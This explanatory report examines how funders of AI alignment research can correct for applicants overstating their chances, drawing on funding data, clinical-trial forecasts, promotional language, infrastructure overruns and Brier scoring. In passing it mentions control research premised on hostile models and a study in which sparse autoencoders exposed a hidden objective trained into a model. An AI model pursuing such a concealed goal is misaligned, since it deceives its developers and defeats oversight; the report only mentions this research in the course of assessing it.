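# How to divide money among AI alignment research agendas when applicants overstate their chances

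## Who pays for alignment research and why applicants overstate their chances

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also includes policy, security and the training of new researchers. Its funders worry most about misalignment, in which AI systems "might pursue goals that no one gave them" (Open Philanthropy, *A Call for AI Safety Research*) and harm people in the process. AI companies pay for some of the research by employing their own researchers. Researchers elsewhere depend largely on grants from philanthropists and, to a smaller extent, governments.

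Researchers do not agree on how to solve the problem, so the field consists of competing agendas. An agenda is a line of research with its own theory of how it would reduce risk, and usually several teams pursue it. Some examples:

- Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings, hoping to spot a bad aim before it shows in behaviour.
- Researchers on scalable oversight look for ways to supervise systems whose work is too long or too hard for a person to check unaided.
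- Control researchers assume that a model may be hostile and design safeguards that would hold anyway.
- Some theorists apply the economics of rules, incentives and information to the question of how people could keep advanced AI in check.

Every request for money to pursue any of these states or implies a chance of success *p*, a value *V* if the work succeeds, and a cost *c*. A funder who took all three at face value would rank proposals by expected value per dollar, *p* × *V* / *c*. In practice, the numbers are often left unstated. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide that draws on interviews with grantmakers, people in this field rely mostly on personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the outcomes of similar grants. Even without giving a number, though, an applicant who writes that a method will give reliable oversight is claiming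 a high *p*.

In an invented example, a funder has $10 million, and teams working on agendas A, B and C each ask for $5 million. A is a popular experimental agenda, B is a less popular one, and C is a theoretical agenda that hardly anyone works on. Everyone agrees on the value of success, which is measured in arbitrary points.

| Agenda | Value if it succeeds | Chance the applicant claims | Expected value on that claim | Chance a neutral observer would give | Expected value on the neutral view |
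|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60% | 60 | 20% | 20 |
| B | 100 | 40% | 40 | 30% | 30 |
| C | 500 | 10% | 50 | 5% | 25 |

If the funder relies on the applicants' claims, it pays for A and C and expects 110 points. By a well-informed neutral observer's estimates, that pair is worth 45, while B and C together are worth 55. An applicant's overstatement is the gap between the prospects it claims and the neutral estimate. All three teams overstate, but the funder picks the wrong pair because they do so unevenly: A claims three times its true chance, C claims twice its true chance, and B claims a third more than its true chance. If every team had tripled its true chance, the funder would have expected far too much but still picked the right pair. Real funders don't have the neutral observer's estimates.

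### The funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor to AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient. In 2017, all AI safety donors together gave around $9 million.

The table gives rough public estimates from the summer of 2026 for the main philanthropic funders. The estimates cover AI safety as a whole, and some money appears twice because funders give through one another.

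| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Finds many grants through its own research |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advises large donors and runs its own funds |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Makes grants and investments |
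| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million | Organises grant rounds, mostly with Jaan Tallinn's money |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Supports mainly academic research |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | Lets individual "regrantors" make their own grants |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3 million | no estimate | Makes small grants to individuals and new projects |

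Some of these figures are rough. Longview's figure for 2026 is double what it moved in the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation's covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety. None of the figures separates alignment research from policy work or training. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* mentions a $40 million call for technical safety research among Open Philanthropy's programmes, which gives some indication of the technical share. The Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses its grants by a procedure called the S-process, which the new platform Lightcone Commons also used for its first round.

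The clearest figure for alignment funding alone comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose Alignment Project pools money from governments, companies and philanthropies. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen applications, with £27 million that included £5.6 million from OpenAI. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. AISI first promised another round for the summer, but now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

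Far more money may come when AI companies list on the stock market. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37–100 billion a year to all causes once both companies were public. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy.

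Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, in an offering that raised $81.3 billion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued the charitable commitments of the company and its employees at about $144 billion at the closing price of 23 November. The seven co-founders have separately pledged 80% of their own equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but those pledges are not binding. OpenAI has yet to list. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reported in September that the listing had been delayed to 2027, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) narrows the date to the first half of that year.

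A funder of alignment research should not yet count on much of the money that Anthropic's employees and co-founders may donate. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), and charities in global health and animal welfare hope for the same donations. The co-founders have not decided on recipients. The amounts also depend on AI share prices, as does the money of several existing funders. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and one respondent thought the chance was, if anything, above 10%.

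The people who judge proposals are far scarcer than the money. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 counting programme leaders and advisers. Hazell calls this a low-confidence estimate that took twenty minutes, but it implies that each grantmaker directs tens of millions of dollars a year. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient, regularly saw proposals there that plausibly deserved funding fail or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them. Such busy grantmakers also have little time to check claims, so a boldly written proposal is more likely to pass unexamined.

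### Why grants do worse than promised

People have overstated their claims when asking for research money since at least 1609. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024), a survey of the economics of grants, opens with Galileo, who that year offered the Doge of Venice "a new invention of a telescope". Galileo had only improved the instrument, and he hinted that he could give Venice control over its spread, which he couldn't. Venice gave him a higher salary and tenure. Within a year he had found four moons of Jupiter, named them after the ruling family of Tuscany and taken a better post there. Venice had paid him, but the credit went elsewhere. Galileo was still a superb applicant, and a funder that rejected everyone who exaggerates would have turned him away.

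Economists sort these problems into two kinds. Hidden information is relevant knowledge that only one side has. An alignment team may know, for instance, that its method failed in an unpublished trial on a larger model. Hidden action is behaviour that the other side cannot observe or control, as when a team with a grant quietly moves its best people to another project. Both do harm mainly because the two sides want different things. Carnehl and colleagues point out that the funder wants the best project, while each researcher may care mainly about their own funding. Applicants therefore divide their effort between making the plan good and making it persuasive, and the funder sees the combined result. Help from the funder can make the two harder to tell apart. AISI's staff worked with shortlisted applicants to sharpen their plans and theories of change before the expert reviewers saw them,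 which may well have improved the projects but must also have made the proposals better written.

Hidden information only partly explains why grants fall short of funders' expectations. Applicants may also be sincerely optimistic or deliberately exaggerating, or the shortfall may be a side effect of how the funder chooses grants. These causes call for different remedies.

Some applicants overstate their chances because they are sincerely too optimistic. People who have lost faith in an agenda tend to leave it, so those who still apply for money to pursue it are likely to be the hopeful ones. Rewarding these applicants for candour will not correct their estimates, because they already report what they believe. Outside evidence helps, especially the base rate, which is the share of comparable past projects that succeeded.

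Deliberate exaggeration is different because the applicant has a more accurate estimate than the one they present. For example, a team that privately expects a 20% chance of success writes as if it were 60%. The funder can check the claim or set up the grant so that the applicant doesn't benefit from inflating it. 80,000 Hours warns that applicants may skew what they tell a grantmaker, and recommends asking people who have worked closely with them and neutral experts who can judge their work.

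A funder that picks the proposals with the highest estimates will tend to be disappointed by the results, even if every applicant is honest. Suppose the estimates are right on average, but some are too high and others too low. The proposals at the top of the ranking will tend to be those whose estimates are too high. This is called the optimizer's curse, and a funder can correct for it only by adjusting its own estimates, since no applicant is exaggerating.

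Team A's claim of 60% could come from any mix of these causes, and A's failure would not show which. The cause matters because a penalty for missing a promised result, though aimed at applicants who knowingly exaggerate, also hits sincere optimists and the unlucky. It hits Team C hardest, because C would fail nine times in ten even if its claim were exactly true. The penalty can therefore drive out a neglected approach, meaning an agenda with little money and few researchers relative to its plausible value.

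Funders add to these pressures. *Our grantmaking process* describes one fund's "hits-based giving", which accepts a high risk of failure if success could be worth a great deal. This is sensible for a portfolio, but it gives applicants a reason to inflate the value of success, which is even harder to check than its probability. The grantmaker who investigated a proposal also has to persuade whoever approves the money, usually someone with less time and context, and Hazell counts this advocacy as a big part of the job. The approver may therefore hear an inflated claim from a grantmaker who has come to like the project.

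### What makes alignment hard to judge

In some research everyone can recognise success. Carnehl and colleagues give the example of the Wolfskehl Prize, offered from 1908 to the first person to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and collected by Andrew Wiles in 1997. Success in alignment research is rarely that clear. The systems that matter most are more capable than the ones available for testing, so experimental results are evidence about current models, and AISI itself cautions that methods that work on those may not work on future ones. The same announcement nonetheless credits one new grantee's project, the nonprofit LawZero's "Scientist AI", with laying "essential groundwork for aligning superintelligent systems". The grant was new and no superintelligent system existed to test the claim on, so funders appear to overstate too.

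There are also few finished projects to learn from. Open Philanthropy began supporting the field in 2015, when few other philanthropists did, and 80,000 Hours guesses that total philanthropic funding was still under $5 billion by mid-2026, with spending rising steeply towards the end. The best-known successes are often something other than completed research. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs cohorts of around 100 and says that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That is an impressive return on a small grant, but these figures count people, so a funder can't use them to estimate how often an alignment agenda delivers what its advocates promised.

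Experts disagree about which research is valuable, so their judgment may not fill the gap. In a discussion on *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026), a prominent researcher who posts as Buck was glad that the Alignment Research Center had done its theoretical work, judging by what could be known beforehand. Buck thought that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer models in detail, had probably been pretty bad for the field because its researchers could have worked on other things, and wished they had been more careful in claiming progress. Berger and Oehlsen list interpretability among the research they find valuable. Grantmakers differ just as widely. One, in *my grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, wants technical work only if it is ambitious enough that it might apply to strongly superintelligent systems, a test that much work on current models would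 fail.

The idea of overstatement relies on a well-informed neutral observer, which is a problem when such observers disagree. If one would give agenda C a 1% chance and another would give it 10%, the applicant's 10% is a tenfold exaggeration by the first estimate and accurate by the second. Berger and Oehlsen say that, because of this uncertainty, Open Philanthropy deliberately supports people who disagree with it and with each other. That protects against backing a single wrong theory, but it doesn't settle how much money each theory should get.

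Time pressure makes these problems worse. A funder of ordinary science can wait ten years, see which lines of work succeeded and move its money to them. Many alignment funders think that transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, could arrive before they can do the same. They are also under pressure to decide quickly, which leaves less time to check applications. 80,000 Hours describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI company, had other offers, and would probably not have founded their organisation if Coefficient had moved more slowly.

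### Reasons to think the problem is smaller

A good deal of alignment money goes to projects that funders helped to start or shape. Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving look for gaps, write up projects they would like to see and recruit people to run them. Jake Mendel, who works on technical safety there, spends most of the time getting better proposals from researchers, according to a passage Hazell quotes. Coefficient has paused an open call in AI governance partly to free staff for such work, and its *Project Tailwind* is a call for founders to work on problems that nobody has taken responsibility for. A researcher has less need to oversell when a funder has approached them than when they are competing with 800 others.

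The forecast may still be unsound when the idea came from the funder, because the funder may be too optimistic as well, and nobody in the conversation is paid to doubt it. Hazell also lists pushing applicants to be more ambitious among the useful things a grantmaker can do. That sometimes produces a better project, but it can also lead applicants to promise more.

Reputation is probably the stronger check. The field is small, its grantmakers consult one another, and most teams will need money again. Hazell expected attempts at deception to be a serious nuisance but found that the vast majority of people were relatively honest and well-intentioned, though "there are grifters out there". This is one person's experience, mainly in governance and policy, and Hazell would not have noticed successful deceptions. It also covers only deliberate exaggeration. Honest people can still be far too hopeful,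 and the optimizer's curse affects honest estimates too.

Reputation also works best where people already know each other. 80,000 Hours notes a problem of adverse selection, in which a proposal that reaches one funder may still be unfunded because better-informed funders turned it down. Established grantmakers can ask others about an applicant, but a newly rich donor choosing among strangers may not know whom to ask. An applicant who does not expect to apply again also has little reason to protect their reputation.

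## Measuring how far claims exceed results

Alignment funders have published very little comparing applicants' predictions with outcomes, so the best evidence on how much applicants overstate their chances comes from other fields. Much of that evidence consists of word counts, which are easy to produce but only loosely related to the chance of success. Fewer studies compare forecasts with outcomes.

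### Forecasts and outcomes in medical trials

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from medicine. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials how likely their trial was to produce a statistically significant result in favour of the treatment, to recruit as many patients as planned, and to finish on time. Of these, 740 answered.

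| Event | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant result for the treatment | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 16 points |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 36 points |
| Completion on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 59 points |

The investigators overstated their chances least when predicting scientific outcomes, but their predictions of finishing on schedule were more than five times the true rate. A funder that cut every claim by the same proportion would therefore cut some too much and others far too little.

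The investigators' forecasts for the main result were too high but still informative. When a trial that succeeded was paired with one that did not, the investigator of the successful trial had given the higher probability about three times in four. By the same measure, the forecasts for recruitment and timing were little better than chance.

The respondents were answering researchers by email and had no money at stake, so the gaps probably reflect sincere optimism more than salesmanship. Applicants to a funder may overstate more. Only 16.7% of those invited took part, and the 104 trials with a main result were the ones that reported soonest, so the exact figures may not apply even to other medical trials.

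Evidence on deliberate exaggeration comes from what researchers admit. Conix, De Peuter and colleagues (2023), in *Questionable research practices in competitive grant funding*, surveyed 704 applicants, reviewers and panel members of the main research funder in Flanders. About 75% of those who answered the question said that in the past decade they had at least sometimes overstated their confidence in a proposal's predictions. Some 28% put themselves at four or higher on a seven-point scale running from "never" to "almost always". Only 12 of the 496 people who answered all the questions for applicants and reviewers reported none of the practices on the list. (The abstract gives this as 12%, but it is 2.4%.)

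People tend to under-report behaviour they have just heard described as questionable, so the true shares may be higher. The survey also measured how often people overstate but not by how much, so someone who writes "will" where "should" would be accurate counts the same as someone who triples a probability.

Application forms may be partly to blame for overstated claims. Most require a timetable, milestones and expected results, although nobody can predict the course of research in such detail. Conix, De Block and Vaesen (2021), in *Grant writing and grant peer review as questionable research practices*, argue that this forces even scrupulous applicants to make claims they cannot justify. They present no measurements, but their argument points to a simple improvement. Funders could ask applicants for the probability of achieving each result instead of a promise to achieve it.

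### Promotional wording

Researchers know much more about how applicants write than about how well they predict. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022) analysed 901,717 abstracts of projects that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1985 and 2020. It identified 139 adjectives, such as "novel", "critical" and "transformative", that a writer could delete or swap for a neutral word without losing information. The share of abstracts containing at least one of these adjectives rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020.

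The 130 adjectives that became more common rose by an average of 1,378%, but that average can exaggerate the trend because it is driven mostly by words that hardly anyone used in 1985. For example, "sustainable" appeared once that year, and its use then rose by 25,157%. Promotional words as a whole roughly doubled, from about 6,000 per million words to 13,000, according to *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024).

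Millar and colleagues studied only funded applications, so they could not tell whether promotional words help applicants win funding. Peng and colleagues studied both funded and rejected proposals, including 13,520 to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, and 3,210 from staff at one American university to the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). At the Danish foundation, one extra promotional word per hundred was associated with about 46% higher odds of funding, after the researchers adjusted for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, age, gender and other factors.

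One extra promotional word per hundred is a big change, though, because the typical proposal contains only one per hundred. In *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024), largely the same team, looked again at the biomedical proposals and found similar odds. In the raw data, promotional words made up 1.02% of the text of proposals the foundation funded and 0.98% of those it rejected, a difference of about one word in a proposal of average length.

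The association also doesn't show that promotional words mislead anyone, since some applicants may be accurately describing their work as innovative. Peng and colleagues found that proposals with more of these words also cited more unusual combinations of earlier work, their measure of novelty, and that the funded ones led to papers in journals with higher citation rates.

Promotional wording is different from a false probability. An applicant can call a method revolutionary and still give it an honest 5% chance, or claim an inflated 90% in plain prose. A funder that marked proposals down for promotional wording would miss the inflated 90% and might penalise novel work. It would also penalise newcomers, since the youngest applicants in the Danish data used nearly 50% more promotional words than the oldest.

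### Proposals written with AI

Language models have since made persuasive prose almost effortless to produce. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained confidential NSF and NIH proposals from two American universities, including rejected ones, and added every public award from 2021 to 2025. To estimate AI use, they had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, compared its word choices with those in the originals, and looked for the same differences in later abstracts. AI use rose sharply from 2023. One group of applicants hardly used it, while another showed traces of it in around 10–15% of sentences.

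Proposals with more AI involvement were closer in content to what the agency had funded the year before. For the same investigator, an increase in AI use from the 25th to the 75th percentile went with a drop in distinctiveness of about five percentile points among NSF awards and four among NIH awards. Running old abstracts through a model barely changed their distinctiveness, which suggests that the ideas have converged along with the wording. The same increase in AI use went with a funding chance about four percentage points higher at the NIH, but no detectable difference at the NSF. These results don't prove that AI use caused the differences, since an investigator may use AI more on safe projects.

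Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted words and phrases that language models overuse in 221,425 funded abstracts. After ChatGPT's release, the rate rose by 52% at the NSF, 27% at the NIH and 54% at UK Research and Innovation, Britain's public research funder. It has recently fallen at the NSF and in Britain but is still rising at the NIH. The declines may have occurred because newer models produce fewer of these words or writers have learned to delete them, and not necessarily because researchers are using AI less. Naser warns against treating such counts as a stable measure.

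Neither study tested whether AI leads applicants to claim higher chances of success, but AI probably makes wording less useful as evidence. The Danish proposals date from 2015 to 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT, when applicants had to write a convincing case for an unusual idea themselves. The link between enthusiastic language and real novelty may no longer hold now that any applicant can have AI write enthusiastically about any idea.

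The convergence of proposals is the greater worry for neglected approaches. If reviewers come to expect proposals that resemble last year's winners, a proposal from Team C, whose theoretical agenda hardly anyone works on, will look stranger than before.

Funders have responded with rules on authorship and on volume. In July 2025 the NIH announced that it would not regard applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work, and the NSF encourages applicants to disclose their use of AI, as Qian and colleagues report. The NIH notice also limited each lead investigator to six applications a year, after some had sent more than 40 in a single round. A cap works even if nobody can detect AI text. It also saves reviewers' time, which alignment funders badly need to do, but it doesn't make the six remaining applications any less inflated.

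### Large public projects and the outside view

Builders of railways, dams and bridges have used forecasts to win public money for a century, and many of those forecasts are on record. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) collected data on 2,062 public projects from 104 countries. Average costs exceeded estimates for all eight project types, by amounts ranging from 24% for roads to 85% for dams. On average, rail projects cost 40% more than forecast and carried 34% fewer passengers. A railway with both average errors delivers 47% (0.66 / 1.40) of the promised benefit per unit of cost. The forecasts did not improve over the 86 years of data.

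As in the medical trials, the gap depended on what people were forecasting. On average, planners predicted fairly accurately how much roads, bridges, buildings and power plants would be used, although they got the costs wrong.

Part of the gap may come from how governments choose projects. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that if governments build only what looks good on paper, the projects on record will tend to be those with overestimated benefits and underestimated costs, even if every estimate was honest, which is another example of the optimizer's curse. The figures are also a poor guide to which projects were worth building, because they mostly measure benefits by first-year use, and a railway can carry fewer passengers than forecast in its first year and still be worth building.

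The remedy that Flyvbjerg has promoted is reference class forecasting, which starts from the results of similar past projects and largely ignores the details of the plan. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out the steps:

1. Find a class of past projects that is large enough for statistics and similar enough to be comparable.
2. Work out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
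3. Decide where in the distribution the new project belongs.

The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and Kahneman illustrated it with a story. He was once on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members guessed that the work would take between 18 and 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The expert also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result. The expert had known how similar teams fared but had not thought to use that knowledge.

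Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) reports that average cost overruns then fell from 38% to 5%. This evidence is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. The 38% comes from an earlier government review of other projects, because the original records no longer existed. The method also works by raising the budget, so a project that would once have had a budget of 100 and cost 138 now gets a budget closer to 138 and stays within it. The forecast is better, which was the aim, but the project is no cheaper, and managers with a generous budget may spend it.

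Park also reports that Flyvbjerg and Kahneman disagreed about how well the method works when people misstate their forecasts on purpose. Flyvbjerg expected it to achieve little, while Kahneman thought it would still work if an independent body did the checking. The lesson for a funder from Kahneman's condition is to choose the reference class itself, since an applicant who can choose will pick a flattering one.

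To try this on Team A, a funder could list the methods researchers announced over the past five years for detecting misbehaviour in AI models, and count how many still worked when someone else tried them on a larger model. If 6 of 30 did (invented figures), the funder would start from a base rate of 20% and ask what, if anything, makes A's method better than the others. The funder would calculate separately how far to move A's claimed 60% towards 20%.

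Team C's chances are harder to estimate. There may be no comparable projects, or only three, and a class wide enough for statistics, such as all theoretical research in computer science, would be too varied to support much of a conclusion about C. Flyvbjerg concedes that precedents are hard to find for unfamiliar technologies and that the method can miss extreme outcomes, which are what a funder of long shots is paying for. A missing base rate should leave the funder uncertain about C, but a committee with a firm figure for A and none for C could easily mistake the missing figure for evidence that C's chances are low.

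### Two alignment programmes and what became of them

Some prominent hopes in alignment research can be compared with what happened later. The two best-known examples are laboratory programmes that never went through a grant application, so they are better evidence of how hard such claims are to judge than of how much applicants exaggerate.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share.

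It would be wrong to score this simply as an inflated claim, because OpenAI called the goal ambitious and said that success was not guaranteed. The team had less than one of the four years, which run until July 2027. If the reports about computing power are right, OpenAI fell short as the funder, and the plan was never tried on the announced terms. A fair record of predictions therefore has to include whether the funder kept its side of the agreement. Another weakness is that the goal had a deadline but no definition of what would count as solving the core problems, so people could have argued about the outcome even if the team had survived.

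The second case concerns sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity down into a large number of features, many of which people can interpret. In October 2023 Anthropic used them on a small model and wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was engineering rather than science. By May 2024 it had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

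Google DeepMind's interpretability team then tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, a much simpler method trained directly on the model's internal activity, did better, especially on kinds of request that had not appeared in training. In March 2025 the team published these results and said it would give sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

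That was a setback for one use of the tools. In the same month, Anthropic researchers reported that sparse autoencoders had helped investigators uncover a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. Google DeepMind itself released a large new set of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025. The hopes of 2023 look too high if people expected sparse autoencoders to beat simpler methods at monitoring, and more reasonable if they expected researchers to find the tools useful for exploring a model. Nobody had attached a task, a date and a probability to those hopes, so both readings remain open.

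Even a clear failure would be little evidence that an applicant overstated their chances, because projects honestly described as long shots usually fail too. Funders can detect overstatement only by comparing many recorded predictions with their outcomes.

### Keeping a record of predictions

A funder can build such a record with modest effort:

1. Before the decision, each applicant gives three to five predictions with probabilities. Each needs a date and a test that an outsider could apply. "We will make progress on oversight" fails; "by June the method will catch at least 80% of planted errors in a named test set" passes.
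2. The grantmaker writes down probabilities for the same events before seeing the applicant's figures, which would otherwise pull the grantmaker's own towards them.
3. On the due date, somebody with no stake in the grant records what happened, and notes whether the money and other support arrived as agreed.
4. Once a year, the funder computes the average gap between forecast and outcome for each type of claim, such as research results, replication, hiring and timing.
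5. The funder does the same for a random sample of rejected applicants who went ahead with other money.

Comparing funded projects with the sample of rejected ones helps to separate the optimizer's curse from inflated estimates. If the gap between claims and results is large among funded projects and close to zero among rejected ones, the way the funder chooses is a likely cause. If it is large in both groups, the estimates are inflated. The comparison is rough because rejected teams that found money elsewhere are probably better than those that gave up.

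The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score. For each prediction, take the probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *n* is the number of predictions, *p* the probability and *o* the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose that Team A and the grantmaker made these four predictions (all figures invented):

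| Prediction | Team A | Grantmaker | Outcome | A's squared error | Grantmaker's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method works on a small model | 90% | 70% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Method works on a model ten times larger | 70% | 30% | No | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Another team reproduces the result | 60% | 40% | No | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Team hires two researchers by March | 80% | 60% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.16 |
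| **Average** | **75%** | **50%** | **50%** | **0.225** | **0.125** |

The grantmaker's Brier score is clearly better than A's. But A also beats the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%, even though it overstated its chances by 25 percentage points on average. The Brier score depends both on whether forecasts are too high or too low overall and on how well they separate likely events from unlikely ones, so a funder interested in overstatement also needs the average gap between forecasts and results. A's gap varied by type of claim, from 40 points too high on the three research claims to 20 points too low on hiring.

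Four predictions are far too few to show that an applicant overstates its chances. Even if A's probabilities had been exactly right, the gap would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 21 points. With 100 similar, independent predictions, that falls to about 4 points. Few alignment teams will ever make 100 scored predictions, so a funder will learn about types of claim long before it learns much about individual applicants.

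Overstatement is even harder to measure for long shots. Misstating a probability raises a forecaster's Brier score, on average, by the square of the error. Team A claims 60% when the neutral estimate is 20%, which adds 0.4², or 0.16. Team C claims 10% when the neutral estimate is 5%, doubling its true chance, but this adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, which is too little to notice. To tell a 5% success rate from a 10% one with reasonable confidence, the funder would need outcomes from roughly 140 projects like C's. So for neglected, high-risk agendas, it has to score intermediate predictions, such as whether C will prove a particular lemma by autumn, and accept that these give only limited evidence about the final 10%.

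### What funders have learned from their own forecasts

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has asked its grantmakers for predictions of this kind for years. Javier Prieto's *How accurate are our predictions?* (2022) analysed the 743 that had come due by March of that year. Staff were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 60% chance, for example, happened about 60% of the time, but predictions at 90% or above came true less often than they should have. The overall Brier score was 0.217, only a little better than the 0.25 earned by always predicting 50%. Prieto credited calibration for what was good about the score and saw more room for improvement in distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

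The medical investigators showed nearly the opposite pattern. Their forecasts were much too high, but they were fairly good at separating successes from failures on the main result. This suggests that a funder could use its own records to set the overall level of the probabilities and use applicants' estimates to help rank the proposals. That only works if applicants answer as candidly as the investigators presumably did, and applicants who know that a higher number improves their ranking have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

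Prieto's figures cover all of Open Philanthropy's causes, and about half of the predictions were about events no more than two years away. The predictions were more about what grantees would do, such as hiring or publishing, than about whether the work would eventually reduce risk. A grantmaker could be perfectly calibrated on such questions and still fund the wrong agenda.

A smaller study closer to alignment research, Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), followed up on 23 of that fund's grants. Sempere judged that six had gone better than expected, five as well as expected, and three less well than hoped, and that three had failed. There was too little information to judge the other six. So 11 of the 17 grants with a verdict (65%) met or beat expectations, but the share drops to 48% if all six unknowns were failures. Sempere also had to reconstruct the expectations,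 because there were no dated predictions to score.

Outsiders can rarely repeat this kind of check. Hazell says that a good grant leaves nothing public for peers to judge, and many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to describe. A funder with such grants can still score its predictions privately and publish the totals by type of claim, as Open Philanthropy did in 2022, without naming grantees.

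## Discounting the claimed chances of success

A funder that knows roughly how far applicants overstate their chances can subtract the average exaggeration from each new claim. This correction isn't enough, because choosing the best-looking proposals leads to disappointment even when every applicant is honest.

### The optimizer's curse

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates the problem with three options that are each worth zero. An analyst's estimates of their values are right on average, but each contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, and that estimate averages 0.85 even though the option is worth zero.

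All three estimates fall below zero only one time in eight, so seven times in eight the winner looks better than it is.

Expected disappointment grows with the number of options. With 30 worthless options, it is about twice the standard deviation of the errors in the estimates, according to Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Picking many winners instead of one reduces it only a little. If a funder chose the 60 highest-rated of 800 equally good proposals, roughly the numbers in the first round of AISI's Alignment Project, even unbiased estimates would overrate the winners by an average of 1.9 standard deviations.

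Real proposals differ in value, which reduces the optimizer's curse. If the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. Both results come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. Their original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a faulty simulation, so the curse fades more slowly than that paper reported. A funder with a shortlist of similar-looking proposals should expect results near the worse end of this range.

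The curse also distorts which proposals get chosen when some estimates are less reliable than others. A less reliable estimate is more likely to be far too high, so ranking proposals by their raw estimates unfairly favours unfamiliar approaches, which the funder understands least. Any correction will lower these approaches in the ranking, by an amount that depends on numbers the funder has to choose.

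### The correction

Smith and Winkler recommend "disciplined skepticism". The funder starts from its prior, which is what it believes about a class of projects before reading a particular proposal, and adjusts that belief only as far as the reliability of the proposal's claim justifies. This adjustment, called shrinkage, moves the claimed chance of success towards the average for comparable projects, and moves it further when the claim is less reliable.

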